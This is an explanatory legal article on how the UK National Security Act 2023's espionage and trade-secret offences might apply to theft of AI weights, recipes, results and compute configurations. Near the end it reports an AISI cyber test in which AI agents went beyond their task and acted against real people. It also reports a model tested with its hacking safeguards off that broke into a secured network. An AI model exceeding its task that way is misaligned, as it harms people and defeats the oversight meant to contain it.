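# Applying the UK National Security Act 2023 to theft of AI model weights and research

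## The Act and the AI assets it might protect

The *National Security Act 2023* is the principal UK statute on espionage, sabotage and covert interference by foreign states. It repealed the Official Secrets Acts of 1911, 1920 and 1939 and replaced them with new offences. Two of these concern taking information. Section 1 covers information guarded to protect the country's safety or interests, and section 2 covers trade secrets. Both came into force on 20 December 2023. Neither section mentions artificial intelligence, so whether they protect an AI laboratory's work depends on how their very general wording applies to it.

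Suppose a researcher is in her last month at a London laboratory that trains large language models. She copies a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at some point in its training) onto a portable drive, along with her notes on how the team trained it. She then takes the drive abroad to a new job. Her old employer may well have grounds to sue. Whether she has committed a crime under the Act depends on what exactly the drive held, how closely the laboratory guarded it, what her contract allowed, and above all whether a foreign state was behind the new job or was part of her plans.

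The Home Office's *National Security Act 2023 Explanatory Notes* (2023) include an example somewhat similar to the case of a departing AI researcher. A disgruntled former employee of a British company knows a secret about civil nuclear technology and travels abroad to disclose it, intending to benefit a foreign power. According to the notes, this is an offence. But the intention and the technology's status as a trade secret are both given in the example, and they are the two points most likely to be in dispute in the researcher's case.

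### What a laboratory has that is worth taking

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them, along with suitable chips and software, can run the model without paying to train it, adapt it to new uses, and train away many of the refusals that the developer built in. The owner may not notice that the weights have been copied, since the originals stay in place. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which is a lot to send over a monitored network but can fit on a portable drive. Laboratories also save many copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, in case a run fails, and a late checkpoint can be nearly as useful as the finished model. They normally keep the weights and checkpoints on storage that only some staff can access, and let customers use the model through a website or programming interface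 without receiving the weights. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone may download their weights.

A training recipe is the data mixture, settings, schedule and order of steps that a team uses to train a model. A thief who has only the recipe still needs data, chips and money to train a model, but can skip the long series of failed runs that went into finding the recipe. Much of the recipe also carries over to the next model. Recipes are hard to secure because they are spread across code, configuration files, internal documents and chat messages. The people who developed them also remember a good deal, and passwords can't protect what they remember.

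A laboratory's unpublished results include how performance changes with more data or computing power, how two methods compare, and which promising ideas failed. A record of failures can be as useful to a rival as a record of successes, because it can save the rival months of work on the same ideas. Researchers keep these results in experiment logs, slides and draft papers. Many results do not stay secret for long, since the laboratory may publish them or another group may find the same thing.

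A compute configuration is the way engineers arrange and tune chips, network links and software to train or run a model. Large training runs divide the work among thousands of chips, and this division determines how much of the hardware's time goes to useful calculation. A stolen configuration makes the thief's runs cheaper and more reliable, but only to the extent that the thief's machines resemble the victim's. The configuration is recorded in launch scripts, scheduler settings and low-level code. Some of this material may belong to a cloud provider or chip maker, which makes it harder to establish who can permit copying.

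Theft of hardware secrets close to this last category has already led to convictions in the United States. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Lyons (2026) described the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer found guilty on fourteen counts of economic espionage and trade secret theft. Ding took more than two thousand pages, including designs for the sixth generation of Google's Tensor Processing Unit, an AI chip, and then openly pitched the designs to investors in China. The case shows that a thief may expect to make money from such material without owning a finished model, but one case is not enough to support Lyons's broader conclusion that stolen technology has become a qualification for venture funding in China.

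The form of these assets should cause little difficulty under the British Act. Both sections cover any "information, document or other article", and section 34 adds that information includes tactics, techniques and procedures, which describes a training recipe fairly well. The Home Office's notes give raw data and a memory stick as examples under section 1. So the researcher's drive is an article and the checkpoint on it is information. A recipe she has only memorised is also information, though proving that she took it could be difficult.

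### The two offences side by side

| | Section 1: protected information | Section 2: trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Anything to which access is restricted, or would reasonably be expected to be, to protect the UK's safety or interests | Anything that meets three tests: not generally known in its field, valuable because of that, and of a kind one would expect to be guarded |
| Which acts count | Obtaining, copying, recording, retaining, disclosing or providing access | The same acts, if unauthorised |
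| What the person must know, or ought reasonably to know | That the purpose of the conduct is prejudicial to the UK's safety or interests | That the conduct is unauthorised |
| Must the prosecution prove prejudice to the UK? | Yes, as the purpose of the conduct; actual damage is not required | No |
| Maximum sentence | Life imprisonment | 14 years' imprisonment |

The London researcher may have performed several of the listed acts before she reaches the airport. She copied the checkpoint while she still worked at the laboratory, and she retains it for as long as she possesses or controls the drive. If she hands the checkpoint to her new employer, she discloses it, and if she only passes on a password, she provides access. Any one of these acts can support a charge if the other elements of the offence are present, so a prosecutor does not have to wait for a handover.

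Under section 2, her conduct is unauthorised if she has neither the right to decide whether it is allowed nor the consent of someone who does. Permission to open a file at work does not cover keeping it afterwards. The Home Office's notes give a nearly identical example of a person who breaches the terms of their employment to retain information after leaving an organisation.

Both offences cover constructive knowledge as well as actual knowledge, meaning what a person ought reasonably to know given the other things they know. Hall (2025) says in *State Threats Legislation in 2024* that this mental element is likely to be the main issue in trials under the Act. Jonathan Hall KC, a barrister, was the first independent reviewer of state threats legislation, appointed by the Home Secretary to report on how the Act works. On Hall's reading of section 1, a defendant does not have to know or suspect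 that the information is protected. It is enough that they obtained it for a purpose they knew, or ought to have known, was prejudicial, and that the link to a foreign power exists.

Section 2's most striking feature is that it has no prejudice test. The government's factsheet *New espionage offences* (2025) justifies this by the "inherent wrongness" of states seeking to acquire British trade secrets, and by the wider harm to industry that follows. Hall connects the missing test with the lower maximum sentence, but adds that 14 years is still heavy for dealing in private information. Section 2 therefore looks like the easier route for prosecuting a researcher who took a model checkpoint. The prosecutor must prove that the checkpoint was a trade secret and that the researcher knew or ought to have known she had no authority to take it, but need not prove that her purpose was prejudicial to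 the country.

Both offences also require the foreign power condition to be met, which means the conduct must be for or on behalf of a foreign power, or intended to benefit one. Hall points out that this condition is the only national security element of the section 2 offence. If it is not met, a researcher who takes a training recipe to an ordinary commercial rival commits no offence under either section.

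Parliament widened this element in July 2026. The new statute received Royal Assent on 8 July, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *UK National Security (State Threats) Act 2026*, and lets the Home Secretary designate bodies involved in threat activity linked to foreign powers. It adds a "designated body condition" to sections 1 and 2 as an alternative to the foreign power condition, and the two work in the same way, according to the Home Office's *National Security (State Threats) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). Acting for a designated body, or intending to benefit one, can now satisfy this element. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps was among the first bodies designated, according to the Home Office's *Support for IRGC outlawed in crackdown on foreign state proxies* (2026).

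In England and Wales, a prosecution under either section also needs the consent of the Attorney General, the government's chief law officer. The Advocate General for Northern Ireland must consent to prosecutions there, and the Act sets no such requirement for Scotland. The Crown Prosecution Service sends the Attorney General's Office a detailed submission. Hall considers this an effective way to focus minds on whether the evidence is good enough and whether a trial would serve the public interest. Hall also stresses that the Attorney General must decide independently of ministerial colleagues, because governments take a close interest in cases with a diplomatic side. The need for consent does not change what the Act forbids. A researcher who wants to know whether she may keep her notes gets only limited comfort from the thought that nobody would prosecute her in practice, as Hall says of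 people in her position generally.

### What each kind of authority can prove

In December 2025 Hall still described the legislation as largely untested. Any account of what it means for AI laboratories has to rely on sources that vary widely in authority.

The statutory text takes priority because it alone creates the offences. It establishes that copying counts as well as disclosing, and that section 2 does not require prejudice to the UK's safety or interests. Whether experts in the field already know a particular training technique is a question of fact that the text cannot settle, and the answer may change within months.

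Rulings by the senior courts on what the Act means come next, since they bind the courts below. Convictions in the trial courts are weaker evidence of its meaning, because juries give no reasons and a defendant who pleads guilty may never have disputed how the Act should be read. Prosecutions are better evidence of what prosecutors believe they can prove, and with what material.

Where no court has ruled on a phrase in the Act, older decisions on similar wording can help. Hall notes that the three trade-secret tests in section 2 follow the Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018, which govern civil claims between businesses, so civil judgments are the closest thing to case law on the section. Hall uses a 2023 Court of Appeal judgment between two makers of construction machinery to work out when copying a product counts as unauthorised. But the Act and the regulations are not worded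 identically. Civil judges also decide on the balance of probabilities, usually with money or an injunction at stake, and a criminal court may read the same phrase more narrowly when a conviction can lead to prison.

The Explanatory Notes carry less authority than court decisions. They state on their first page that they are not part of the Act and that Parliament has not endorsed them. Judges may consult such notes for background, and their examples are good evidence of what the Home Office wanted the Act to cover. In one example, an employee discloses a secret about "sensitive artificial intelligence technology" to someone working for a foreign power, so the Home Office plainly had AI companies in mind. The example does not show that weights or compute configurations qualify as trade secrets, because it describes the technology as a trade secret from the start. The notes are also imprecise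 in places. Their summary of section 1 refers to whether the person's conduct is prejudicial, whereas the test in the Act concerns the purpose of the conduct, and they cite section 32 for a condition that is in section 31.

The independent reviewer's report is the most careful public reading of the Act. Hall had access to secret material and was not arguing for either side. However, the report is not legally binding, and Hall drafted it shortly after the Act came into force, before any prosecutions could inform it. Hall also disagrees with the government on at least one important point. Ministers said that people who act unwittingly would be safe, but Hall finds it difficult to read the word "reasonably" in the knowledge test without concluding that a court can convict people for what they should have known. Rupert Jones, who took over as reviewer in November 2026 according to the Independent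 Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Welcome to the Independent Reviewer's website*, might take a different view.

Official guidance on the Act calls for caution. The factsheet *New espionage offences* describes section 1 as protecting "the government's sensitive information", which would exclude a private laboratory's information. The Act contains no such limit, and Hall reads it as covering information that no official has ever held. The factsheet dates from the passage of the Bill, and although the government updated it in June 2025, its annex still describes the separate offence of assisting a foreign intelligence service in words that Parliament replaced before the Bill became law. Guidance and warnings cannot alter the offence, but if a researcher has read a warning about a particular recruiter, a court can take that into account when it considers what she ought to have realised.

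Foreign cases carry the least weight on questions of law. Ding's conviction, for example, cannot show what section 2 means, because an American jury applies American statutes. Foreign cases are more useful on questions of fact, because investigators in any country must show which files a suspect took and what the suspect meant to do with them.

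## Are weights, recipes, results and compute configurations trade secrets?

A trade secret under section 2 must meet all three tests in subsection (2). First, it must not be "generally known by, or available to" people with knowledge of or expertise in the field. Second, it must have actual or potential industrial, economic or commercial value that would fall, or could reasonably be expected to fall, if it became generally known or available to them. Third, it must be something that "could reasonably be expected to be subject to measures" to prevent that.

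The weights of a closed model meet all three tests fairly easily. Recipes and compute configurations are harder cases, because most of their components are often public. Unpublished results vary so much that a court would have to assess each one separately.

The definition of a trade secret does not depend on whether the defendant thought the information was secret, and the knowledge test in section 2 concerns only whether the conduct was unauthorised. A researcher who wrongly believes that every part of a recipe is public could therefore still commit the offence if she knows she has no permission to take it.

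### The civil definition

The three tests follow the Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018, which use European wording. According to the government's *Consultation on draft regulations concerning trade secrets*, the Regulations were meant to implement a June 2016 EU directive, which member states had to bring into force by 9 June 2018.

| | National Security Act, section 2 | 2018 Regulations |
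|---|---|---|
| What can qualify | Information, a document or another article | Information |
| Secrecy | Not generally known by, or available to, people with knowledge of the field | Not generally known or readily accessible in the relevant circles, "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components" |
| Value | Actual or potential industrial, economic or commercial value that could reasonably be expected to fall if experts had the thing | Commercial value because the information is secret |
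| Protection | One could reasonably expect measures, whether or not anyone took them | The person lawfully in control took reasonable steps |

The Act's definition is plainly wider than the civil one on value and protection. Its secrecy test lacks the civil definition's words about configuration and assembly, and that omission matters a good deal for training recipes.

Civil judgments on confidential information are relevant too, even where nobody relied on the Regulations. According to the law firm Birketts' *How to take advantage of the statutory protection for trade secrets*, the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court found in *Trailfinders v Travel Counsellors* (2020) that the directive's definition of a trade secret is now the best guide to which information is confidential. A criminal court interpreting the secrecy test can therefore draw on more than the handful of cases about the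 Regulations.

### Weights as information and as an "article"

The first question, before the three tests, is whether section 2 covers weights at all. Nobody can read meaning in a trillion numbers, so a defence lawyer might argue that they are not information. Azman (2025), in *Owning the Code, Losing Control*, notes a similar debate in export control over whether trained weights are "specific information" under the Export Control Order 2008, although regulators treat them as embodying technical knowledge when someone uses them for controlled purposes. But the Order covers only specific information that is necessary to develop, produce or use something. Section 2 covers "any information", and a file that lets its holder run a model easily fits that description.

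If a court did not accept that model weights are "information", a prosecutor could argue that they are an "article". The High Court considered that word in a case about model weights, brought by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion. One of Getty's claims required the model to be an "article" that was also an "infringing copy" of its photographs. In her judgment of 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Stability's argument that an article has to be a physical thing. She held that the word's meaning depends on its context and that it is otherwise "no more than a generic term for an object, item or thing". The context here was a copyright statute under which storing a work electronically counts as copying it. She also drew on *Sony v Ball* (2004), in which the court held that a memory chip was an infringing article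 for the fraction of a second that it held copied data.

She concluded that an article is "capable of being an electronic copy stored in intangible form" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025). Otherwise, she reasoned, authors would lose protection whenever the copy was electronic and people dealt with it electronically. Getty still lost this claim because she found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are only the product of patterns and features learnt in training (reproduced by the European Audiovisual Observatory).

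This helps a prosecutor under section 2 only a little. The judge found other statutes' use of "article" unhelpful because the word's meaning depends so heavily on context, and for the same reason her answer does not automatically apply to the National Security Act. Prosecutors also have little need for it, because section 2 lists "information" first, whereas the copyright question depended on the meaning of "article". The phrase "or other article" suggests that the drafter thought of information as one kind of article. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* describes the ruling as an apparent departure from EU copyright principles, but that is no reason to read a British espionage statute narrowly.

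Her finding about what weights contain may turn out to be the more useful one. A researcher accused of taking a checkpoint might say that a model trained on public web pages is only public material in compressed form. The evidence in *Getty* points the other way. The weights of the early Stable Diffusion versions fitted in a file of 3.44 gigabytes, while a dataset used in the training took up around 220 terabytes, and the experts agreed that the weights do not directly store the pixels of the training images. They also agreed that a model can reproduce some of its training images almost exactly, so there may be some public material in the file. But what training adds is new, and nobody could read it off the public data. (Stable Diffusion's own weights would fail the secrecy test for a simpler reason, which is that people could download them.)

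Getty has appealed. When the judge gave permission in December 2025, she saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" and for intangible articles such as software (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*). She refused Stability permission to appeal on a separate trade mark point (Mondaq, *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*). Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

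The outcome of the appeal should matter little to whether weights are trade secrets. Another law firm, Mills & Reeve, expected the argument to focus on whether an infringing copy has to be an actual copy, and on whether the judge was right that Stable Diffusion contained no copies. Neither point concerns intangible articles. Even if the Court of Appeal found copies of some photographs in the model, the weights would still be information, and the rest of the file would be no more widely known.

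### What experts in the field already know

The secrecy test depends on who counts as an expert in "the field". Suppose four leading laboratories have each worked out the same trick for keeping very large training runs stable, and none has published it. Most people who work in machine learning have never heard of it, but nearly everyone in the much smaller group who train the largest models may know it. The Act refers only to the field to which the information relates, and doesn't say how broadly to define that field. The Home Office explains the test by referring to the circles that normally deal with the information, a phrase very close to the civil definition. That points to the smaller group. A narrow field helps the defence in this example, because a trick that all four laboratories use begins to look generally known.

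The Home Office's example of an employee who discloses an AI secret to someone working for a foreign power avoids this difficulty, because the secret is "known only by a few people in their company". The example shows that the Home Office considers that a company's unpublished AI technology can be a trade secret. The Home Office does not specify whether the technology is a set of weights, a method or a piece of software, or what the company did to guard it.

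The test concerns knowledge in the field, so a checkpoint that two hundred employees can open is still secret if nobody outside the company has it. The example in the explanatory notes doesn't mean that only a few people may know a secret, and it would be weak support for a defendant who argued for such a limit. In a passage that Mrs Justice Smith adopted in *Getty*, the Privy Council said that explanatory notes and other external aids "usually play a secondary role", partly because citizens should be able to rely on what they read in the Act itself.

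Weights that a laboratory keeps on its own servers can clearly be trade secrets, because customers can use the model without ever receiving the file. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, report that parties to early American AI cases have relied on a comparison with ordinary software, where source code can remain a trade secret after the compiled program has gone on sale. The case for weights behind an interface is stronger, since a buyer of software at least gets the compiled program. Gershenson and Pope also point out that users of a language model can sometimes obtain proprietary information by asking for it. This can expose the hidden instructions that a company gives its model, but not the weights, which the model cannot recite. Distillation can imitate a model's behaviour, but it does not give anyone the original file.

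*The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights*, an article in *The Leaflet*, is more sceptical. It argues that copyright and trade secret law both struggle to keep up as value moves from source code to weights, leaving contract drafting as the last real defence. That may well be right for copyright, since it is hard to name an author of a trillion numbers that a computer produced by itself, but section 2 requires neither an author nor creative expression. The worry is stronger when a rival rebuilds a model's abilities lawfully than when a departing employee copies the file.

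Recipes have a weaker claim to being trade secrets. Hall observes that academics are used to cooperating and build their careers on open publication, and that the information they publish is not trade secret material. A learning rate published in a conference paper therefore fails the test on its own. It may fail even if hardly anyone has read the paper. The civil definition excludes information that is "readily accessible", which leaves some room to argue about how hard an expert would have to look. The Act instead excludes information that is "available", which covers an obscure paper on a public website. But a choice that an expert could rediscover only through a month of experiments is not available in any ordinary sense.

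Compute configurations resemble recipes here. Chip makers publish tuning guides, and much of the software that divides work between chips is free to download. But outsiders lack the specific configuration that a laboratory chose for a particular model and set of machines, and its measurements of how well that configuration performs.

Results are more or less by definition secret until someone publishes them, so the prosecutor must show that the result was not generally known when the researcher copied, kept or disclosed it.

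### Forty settings, thirty-five of them published

Suppose a recipe has forty settings. Thirty-five appear in published papers and five do not. A researcher takes the whole file.

Each of the five unpublished settings can be a trade secret in its own right if it makes a difference to the model. The researcher has taken all five, so on these facts a prosecutor does not need to argue that a combination of settings is a trade secret. If each setting could plausibly have any of four values, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible sets of values. At £2,000 for each small trial run, a rival would pay about £2 million to test them all. A competent engineer would search more cleverly and spend much less, but would still have to spend something.

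The argument becomes necessary if she takes only the thirty-five, or if the other five had already appeared in a doctoral thesis. The civil definition expressly allows information to be secret in its "precise configuration and assembly" even though every component is well known, but the Act has no equivalent wording.

A defendant would argue that the omission was deliberate. The tests in section 2 follow the civil definition, so the drafter presumably knew of these words and left them out. Courts are reluctant to extend a criminal statute against the accused where its meaning is in real doubt. On this view, a list of thirty-five published settings would not be a trade secret, because each setting is already public.

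The prosecution can reply that section 2 covers "any" information, including the fact that a leading laboratory uses these thirty-five settings together and that they work. That fact is in none of the papers. If the literature offers three competing values for each setting, there are 3³⁵ possible recipes, or about fifty quadrillion. Experts could guess many of the values, but they would not know which guesses were right. Hall also reads the Act as a deliberate attempt to exclude loopholes, especially those that technology might create. Letting a spy take a complete recipe because each line of it had been published somewhere would be a large loophole.

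Export control offers some support by analogy. Azman argues that knowledge someone creates by combining public data and drawing inferences from it can itself become controlled. But the regime he describes concerns what a technology can do, while the test in section 2 concerns what experts know. The analogy therefore shows that lawyers can treat a combination as separate from its parts, but not that Parliament did so in section 2.

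The prosecution probably has the stronger argument where the selection took real work, though no court has decided the point under the Act. If the laboratory picked the thirty-five settings from thirty-five different papers after a long series of tests, outsiders do not have that selection. If it copied all thirty-five from a single paper, the combination is already public, and at most the fact that the laboratory uses it remains secret. Similarly, when a company builds a model by further training an open-weight model, the starting weights are public, and any secret lies in what the company changed.

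An indictment therefore has to specify what the secret is. An American law firm's guide on the legal site Mondaq lists identifying the relevant parts of an AI system among the special difficulties of AI trade secrets. A charge that named only "the training recipe" would invite the defence to produce published papers showing that parts of it were already public. A prosecutor would do better to name the five unpublished settings and put forward the full set of forty as a separate secret.

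### Value that would fall with disclosure

Under the second test, the item must have actual or potential industrial, economic or commercial value that is liable to fall if experts in the field had the item. The Act does not set a minimum value or specify whose valuation counts.

For current weights both parts are easy to show. If the weights became public, a company that sells access to the model would have to compete with anyone who could run it without having paid to train it. Old checkpoints are less clear. If the company has replaced a model, and free models now do the same work as well, the old checkpoint may have little value left to lose. A prosecutor would then have to show another source of value, perhaps what a rival could learn from the checkpoint about newer models built from it.

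A good recipe or a well-tuned compute configuration gives its holder an advantage that shrinks once everyone has it. A launch script for a cluster that nobody else owns may be worth very little to outsiders, but it may still reveal that a particular way of dividing up the work saves a tenth of the cost, which would be valuable on any large cluster.

The results of failed experiments may qualify as trade secrets even though the laboratory has no wish to use them. Suppose a team spends £4 million finding out that a promising method stops working above a certain model size. While the result stays secret, rivals may waste similar sums, which gives the laboratory a head start on whatever does work. Publication ends that advantage, so the result loses value, as the test requires. Wright, writing about American law on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, argues that knowing which approaches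 failed is part of what gives AI companies their edge, and that trade secret law suits such knowledge better than patents do. A student blog on foreign law cannot settle the point, but the reasoning fits the British wording. It applies less well where the experiment failed because of a programming error, since news of that would save nobody any money.

The word "potential" allows some early ideas to qualify as trade secrets. The Home Office accepts that potential value "could include an idea in the early stages of development" with no immediate commercial value. That reading is sensible, but not every early idea will qualify. Researchers at different companies often have the same idea in the same month because they read the same papers, and such an idea may fail the secrecy test whatever its value. An idea supported by some early measurements is much more likely to qualify.

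A result that the laboratory plans to publish in three weeks is also a difficult case. Three weeks' warning of a new method can be worth money to a competitor, and the company may want to file a patent or launch a product before publishing. But if the only thing at stake is which team gets the credit, it is hard to call the loss industrial, economic or commercial. A researcher who keeps her copy after the paper appears is no longer keeping a trade secret, at least as far as the published contents go, but if the draft was a trade secret when she copied it, later publication does not change that.

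Safety findings fit the test worst. A laboratory that discovers a training method that makes models refuse dangerous requests more reliably may lose nothing if its competitors adopt it. It may even want them to, since an accident at one company can damage the whole industry. Such a finding could be extremely valuable and still fail the test, because disclosure would not reduce its value. The answer would be different if the company sold its models by advertising them as safer than its competitors' models.

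If the finding is an internal report on a way round the laboratory's own safeguards, disclosure would embarrass the company and could drive away customers. But the test concerns the value of the information, and harm to the company's reputation does not in itself reduce that value. A prosecutor could argue that early warning of a flaw is valuable to the laboratory until outsiders learn of the flaw and begin to exploit it. That argument is stronger when the laboratory is fixing the flaw than when it has decided to leave it unfixed.

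### What one would expect a laboratory to guard

The third test requires only that the information could reasonably be expected to be subject to measures to keep it from people in the field, "whether or not it is actually subject to such measures". A laboratory that leaves its best checkpoint on a shared drive with no password is still covered. It might well lose a civil claim under the 2018 Regulations, which require the person in control of a secret to have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A researcher could therefore in principle go to prison for taking something that her employer could not claim as a trade secret in the civil courts, although the employer might still sue for breach of contract.

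The civil rule makes businesses bear the consequences of their own carelessness, while section 2 exists because the government regards state-linked theft as a harm in itself. The Home Office explains that the section 1 offence similarly still applies where reasonable protective standards "have for some reason failed", as when a government contractor fails to protect sensitive information as departmental guidelines require. The notes give no such explanation for section 2, but its wording in brackets has the same effect.

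Poor security can still help a defendant in other ways. If the shared drive was open to the whole internet and people in the field had found it, the checkpoint might fail the secrecy test. If the laboratory had no rules about copying, the prosecution would find it harder to show that the researcher ought to have known she lacked permission.

How much context to consider is more open to dispute. The Home Office paraphrases the test as whether the information is "of a kind" that one could reasonably expect to be guarded, though those words are not in the Act. Hall thinks one must consider the surrounding circumstances as well as the information itself. The two approaches usually agree, but they can give different answers for a laboratory with unusual habits. Suppose a company has released the weights of every model it has made, usually within a week of finishing them, and an employee takes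 the newest weights two days before release. Weights of powerful models are certainly the kind of thing that companies guard. It is more doubtful whether anyone could reasonably expect this company to guard these weights, though even an open company may want to control the release date.

Hall's approach is closer to the text, which refers to the particular "information, document or other article" rather than to a category. It also works better for unpublished results. Most laboratories restrict access to their experiment logs, and it is reasonable to expect them to. That expectation is harder to justify for a slide that a researcher has already shown to visitors from three other companies without requiring them to keep it confidential.

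For recipes, the expectation of protective measures depends on the laboratory's publishing habits and how far it has got with the model. Compute configurations are the least predictable, because engineers often discuss them at conferences and in open software projects, and chip makers benefit when everyone uses their products well. A laboratory might also restrict a configuration to protect its network from intruders, which would still be a measure that keeps the configuration from others in the field.

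The American guide on Mondaq warns that new AI rules provide for safety or oversight disclosures that may conflict with trade secret protection. If the law requires a laboratory to publish a safety test result, one could hardly expect the laboratory to keep it from experts in the field. That expectation still holds if the result goes only to a regulator, in confidence.

### Verdicts for each asset

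The table assumes a commercial laboratory that has not released the material in question and normally keeps work of that kind inside the company.

| Asset | Not generally known or available? | Value that would fall if experts had it? | Reasonable to expect measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | Yes. Customers can use the model but never receive the file. | Yes for current models. Doubtful for an old checkpoint that free models have overtaken. | Yes, even if the laboratory's actual security was poor. |
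| Training recipe | Yes for unpublished settings. Probably yes for a hard-won selection of published ones, though the Act lacks the civil wording on combinations. | Yes, if it saves a rival failed runs. | Usually, for the full recipe. Less clearly for a single standard setting. |
| Unpublished results | Yes, until someone publishes them or the field learns of them some other way. | Usually, and this includes informative failures. Doubtful for safety findings that the laboratory would gladly share. | Usually. No, if the law requires publication or staff already discuss the result freely with outsiders. |
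| Compute configuration | Partly. Standard settings are public, while the arrangement for a particular cluster often is not. | Yes, where others have similar machines or the method carries over to different ones. | It depends on the laboratory's habits, since engineers share much of this work openly. |

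## Are they protected information?

The weights of a closed commercial model pass the trade-secret tests fairly easily. Whether they are also protected information under section 1 depends on why access to them is restricted. The offence covers only material whose restriction is, or could reasonably be expected to be, "for the purpose of protecting the safety or interests of the United Kingdom". A company that encrypts its weights so that rivals can't run the model for free has restricted access to them, but not obviously for that purpose.

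### Who restricts access, and for what reason

The restriction can take almost any form. Hall points out that the material needs no government marking and that a locked door or a password is enough. Anyone can impose the restriction. If a barrister prosecuting a sensitive espionage trial locks her handwritten notes in a safe at home, the notes are protected information.

The Home Office notes add encryption and buildings with security measures to the list. An AI laboratory uses all of these, so a hasty reader might conclude that every encrypted checkpoint qualifies. But the examples only illustrate how someone might restrict access, and the purpose still has to be the right one. (The notes also mention a "model" as an example of an article, but it appears between a prototype and a memory stick and presumably means a physical object.)

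Hall gives the example of a scientist who restricts access to a process with a military application but overestimates its importance, when it is really just a trade secret. At first glance, Hall says, section 1 would still apply. Similarly, if the founder of a small company encrypts the weights of its customer-service chatbot because they sincerely believe it is a strategic national asset, then on a literal reading the weights are protected information, and whoever takes them risks a much heavier sentence than for taking an ordinary trade secret. Hall would expect prosecutions only where there was some objective risk to the UK. That is a sensible expectation, but the definition itself contains no such limit.

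Information can also remain protected after a leak or theft, because the words about reasonable expectation cover material that nobody guarded properly. Hall notes that a journalist who receives an unmarked document therefore has to work out whether somebody should have protected it. Weights are even harder to judge than documents, because they are a file of numbers, and people can tell little about what the model can do until someone runs it.

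Hall also worries about people who cite a national security reason only when it suits them. In one example, a Chief Whip locks away a record of an MP's misbehaviour, partly because foreign powers could use it for blackmail, and a newspaper gets hold of the story. Hall thinks it would be objectionable to threaten the newspaper with section 1. A laboratory could make a similar threat over an embarrassing safety report. A court should then ask what reason the laboratory gave, before the leak, for restricting the report.

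### Commercial weights and models built for defence

A company whose model writes advertising copy might keep the weights on a secure server because it makes its money by charging for access. It would be a stretch to say that the purpose of this restriction is to help the British economy, although a prosecutor could argue that the company's success has that side effect and that the company knows it. If such side effects were enough, nearly every valuable British trade secret would be protected information, and Parliament would have had little reason to create a separate trade secrets offence with a lower maximum sentence.

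A model built for defence is a much easier case. Suppose a contractor trains a model for the Ministry of Defence to detect submarines from sonar recordings. The contract restricts access to the weights because an enemy who had them could find out which submarines the model misses. The weights are plainly protected information, and so are the test results that list the model's failures, whose loss may be more damaging. In one of the Home Office's examples, a Ministry of Defence contractor keeps classified information about a defence system and discloses it to a foreign state because of a grievance.

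Not everything in the contractor's files would qualify. If the contractor started from an open-weight model, nobody could reasonably expect it to restrict access to the original weights. The same goes for a standard training setting taken from a textbook. But the contractor's choice of open-weight model might be sensitive, since an enemy could study the public version for weaknesses.

Protected information does not have to be useful to the foreign power. Hall gives the example of a person who steals an official document from a government safe, intending to benefit another country, but the document turns out to be useless to it. An early, barely working checkpoint of the sonar model could therefore be enough for section 1, but under section 2 a prosecutor would have to show that it had some value that could be lost.

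### What the AI Security Institute holds

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The government therefore holds AISI's files, but that alone does not make them protected information.

The institute's access to models is the clearest case. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 with the safeguards against hacking switched off. If an employee had passed the login details to a foreign intelligence officer during those four days, the officer would not have obtained the weights, but could have used a capable hacking tool without its normal restraints.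 The login details are information, and the security reason for restricting them is obvious. Hall finds the offence of "providing access" potentially too broad, since it might even cover telling a spy where to find a locked safe, but handing over a working login is well within it.

Whether unpublished results are protected information depends partly on why they were withheld. The institute published its main findings about GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, a little over two weeks after testing ended. If staff withheld the findings because they could have helped attackers, the findings were protected information until then. If staff were only checking the figures and waiting for a publication date, they were not restricting access for security reasons, and a prosecutor would have to argue that one could reasonably expect such a restriction anyway. The case is stronger for detailed logs, because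 a log that shows step by step how a model broke into a well-defended network could help an attacker long after the main findings are public.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and introduced live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. These measures limit what the agents can reach, and do not directly limit who can read the results. But they are good evidence that the institute considers the tests dangerous, which makes it more reasonable to expect restrictions on the most sensitive material they produce.

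Officials who leak can also be prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act 1989, which is still in force. Hall explains that, for an insider, the key difference between the two Acts is the foreign power condition. A leak by an official carries at most two years' imprisonment under the 1989 Act, but can carry a life sentence under section 1 of the 2023 Act if it is done for a foreign power and the other elements of the offence are present. Section 1 has no public interest defence for whistleblowers.

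### Weights locked up because of what the model can do

A commercial model may also be dangerous enough that its weights need guarding, whatever revenue it earns. The institute's December results are the best public evidence of this. It tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. Earlier tests contained a weakness for the models to find, but Zero Energy had "no deliberately planted route to compromise", according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

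GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

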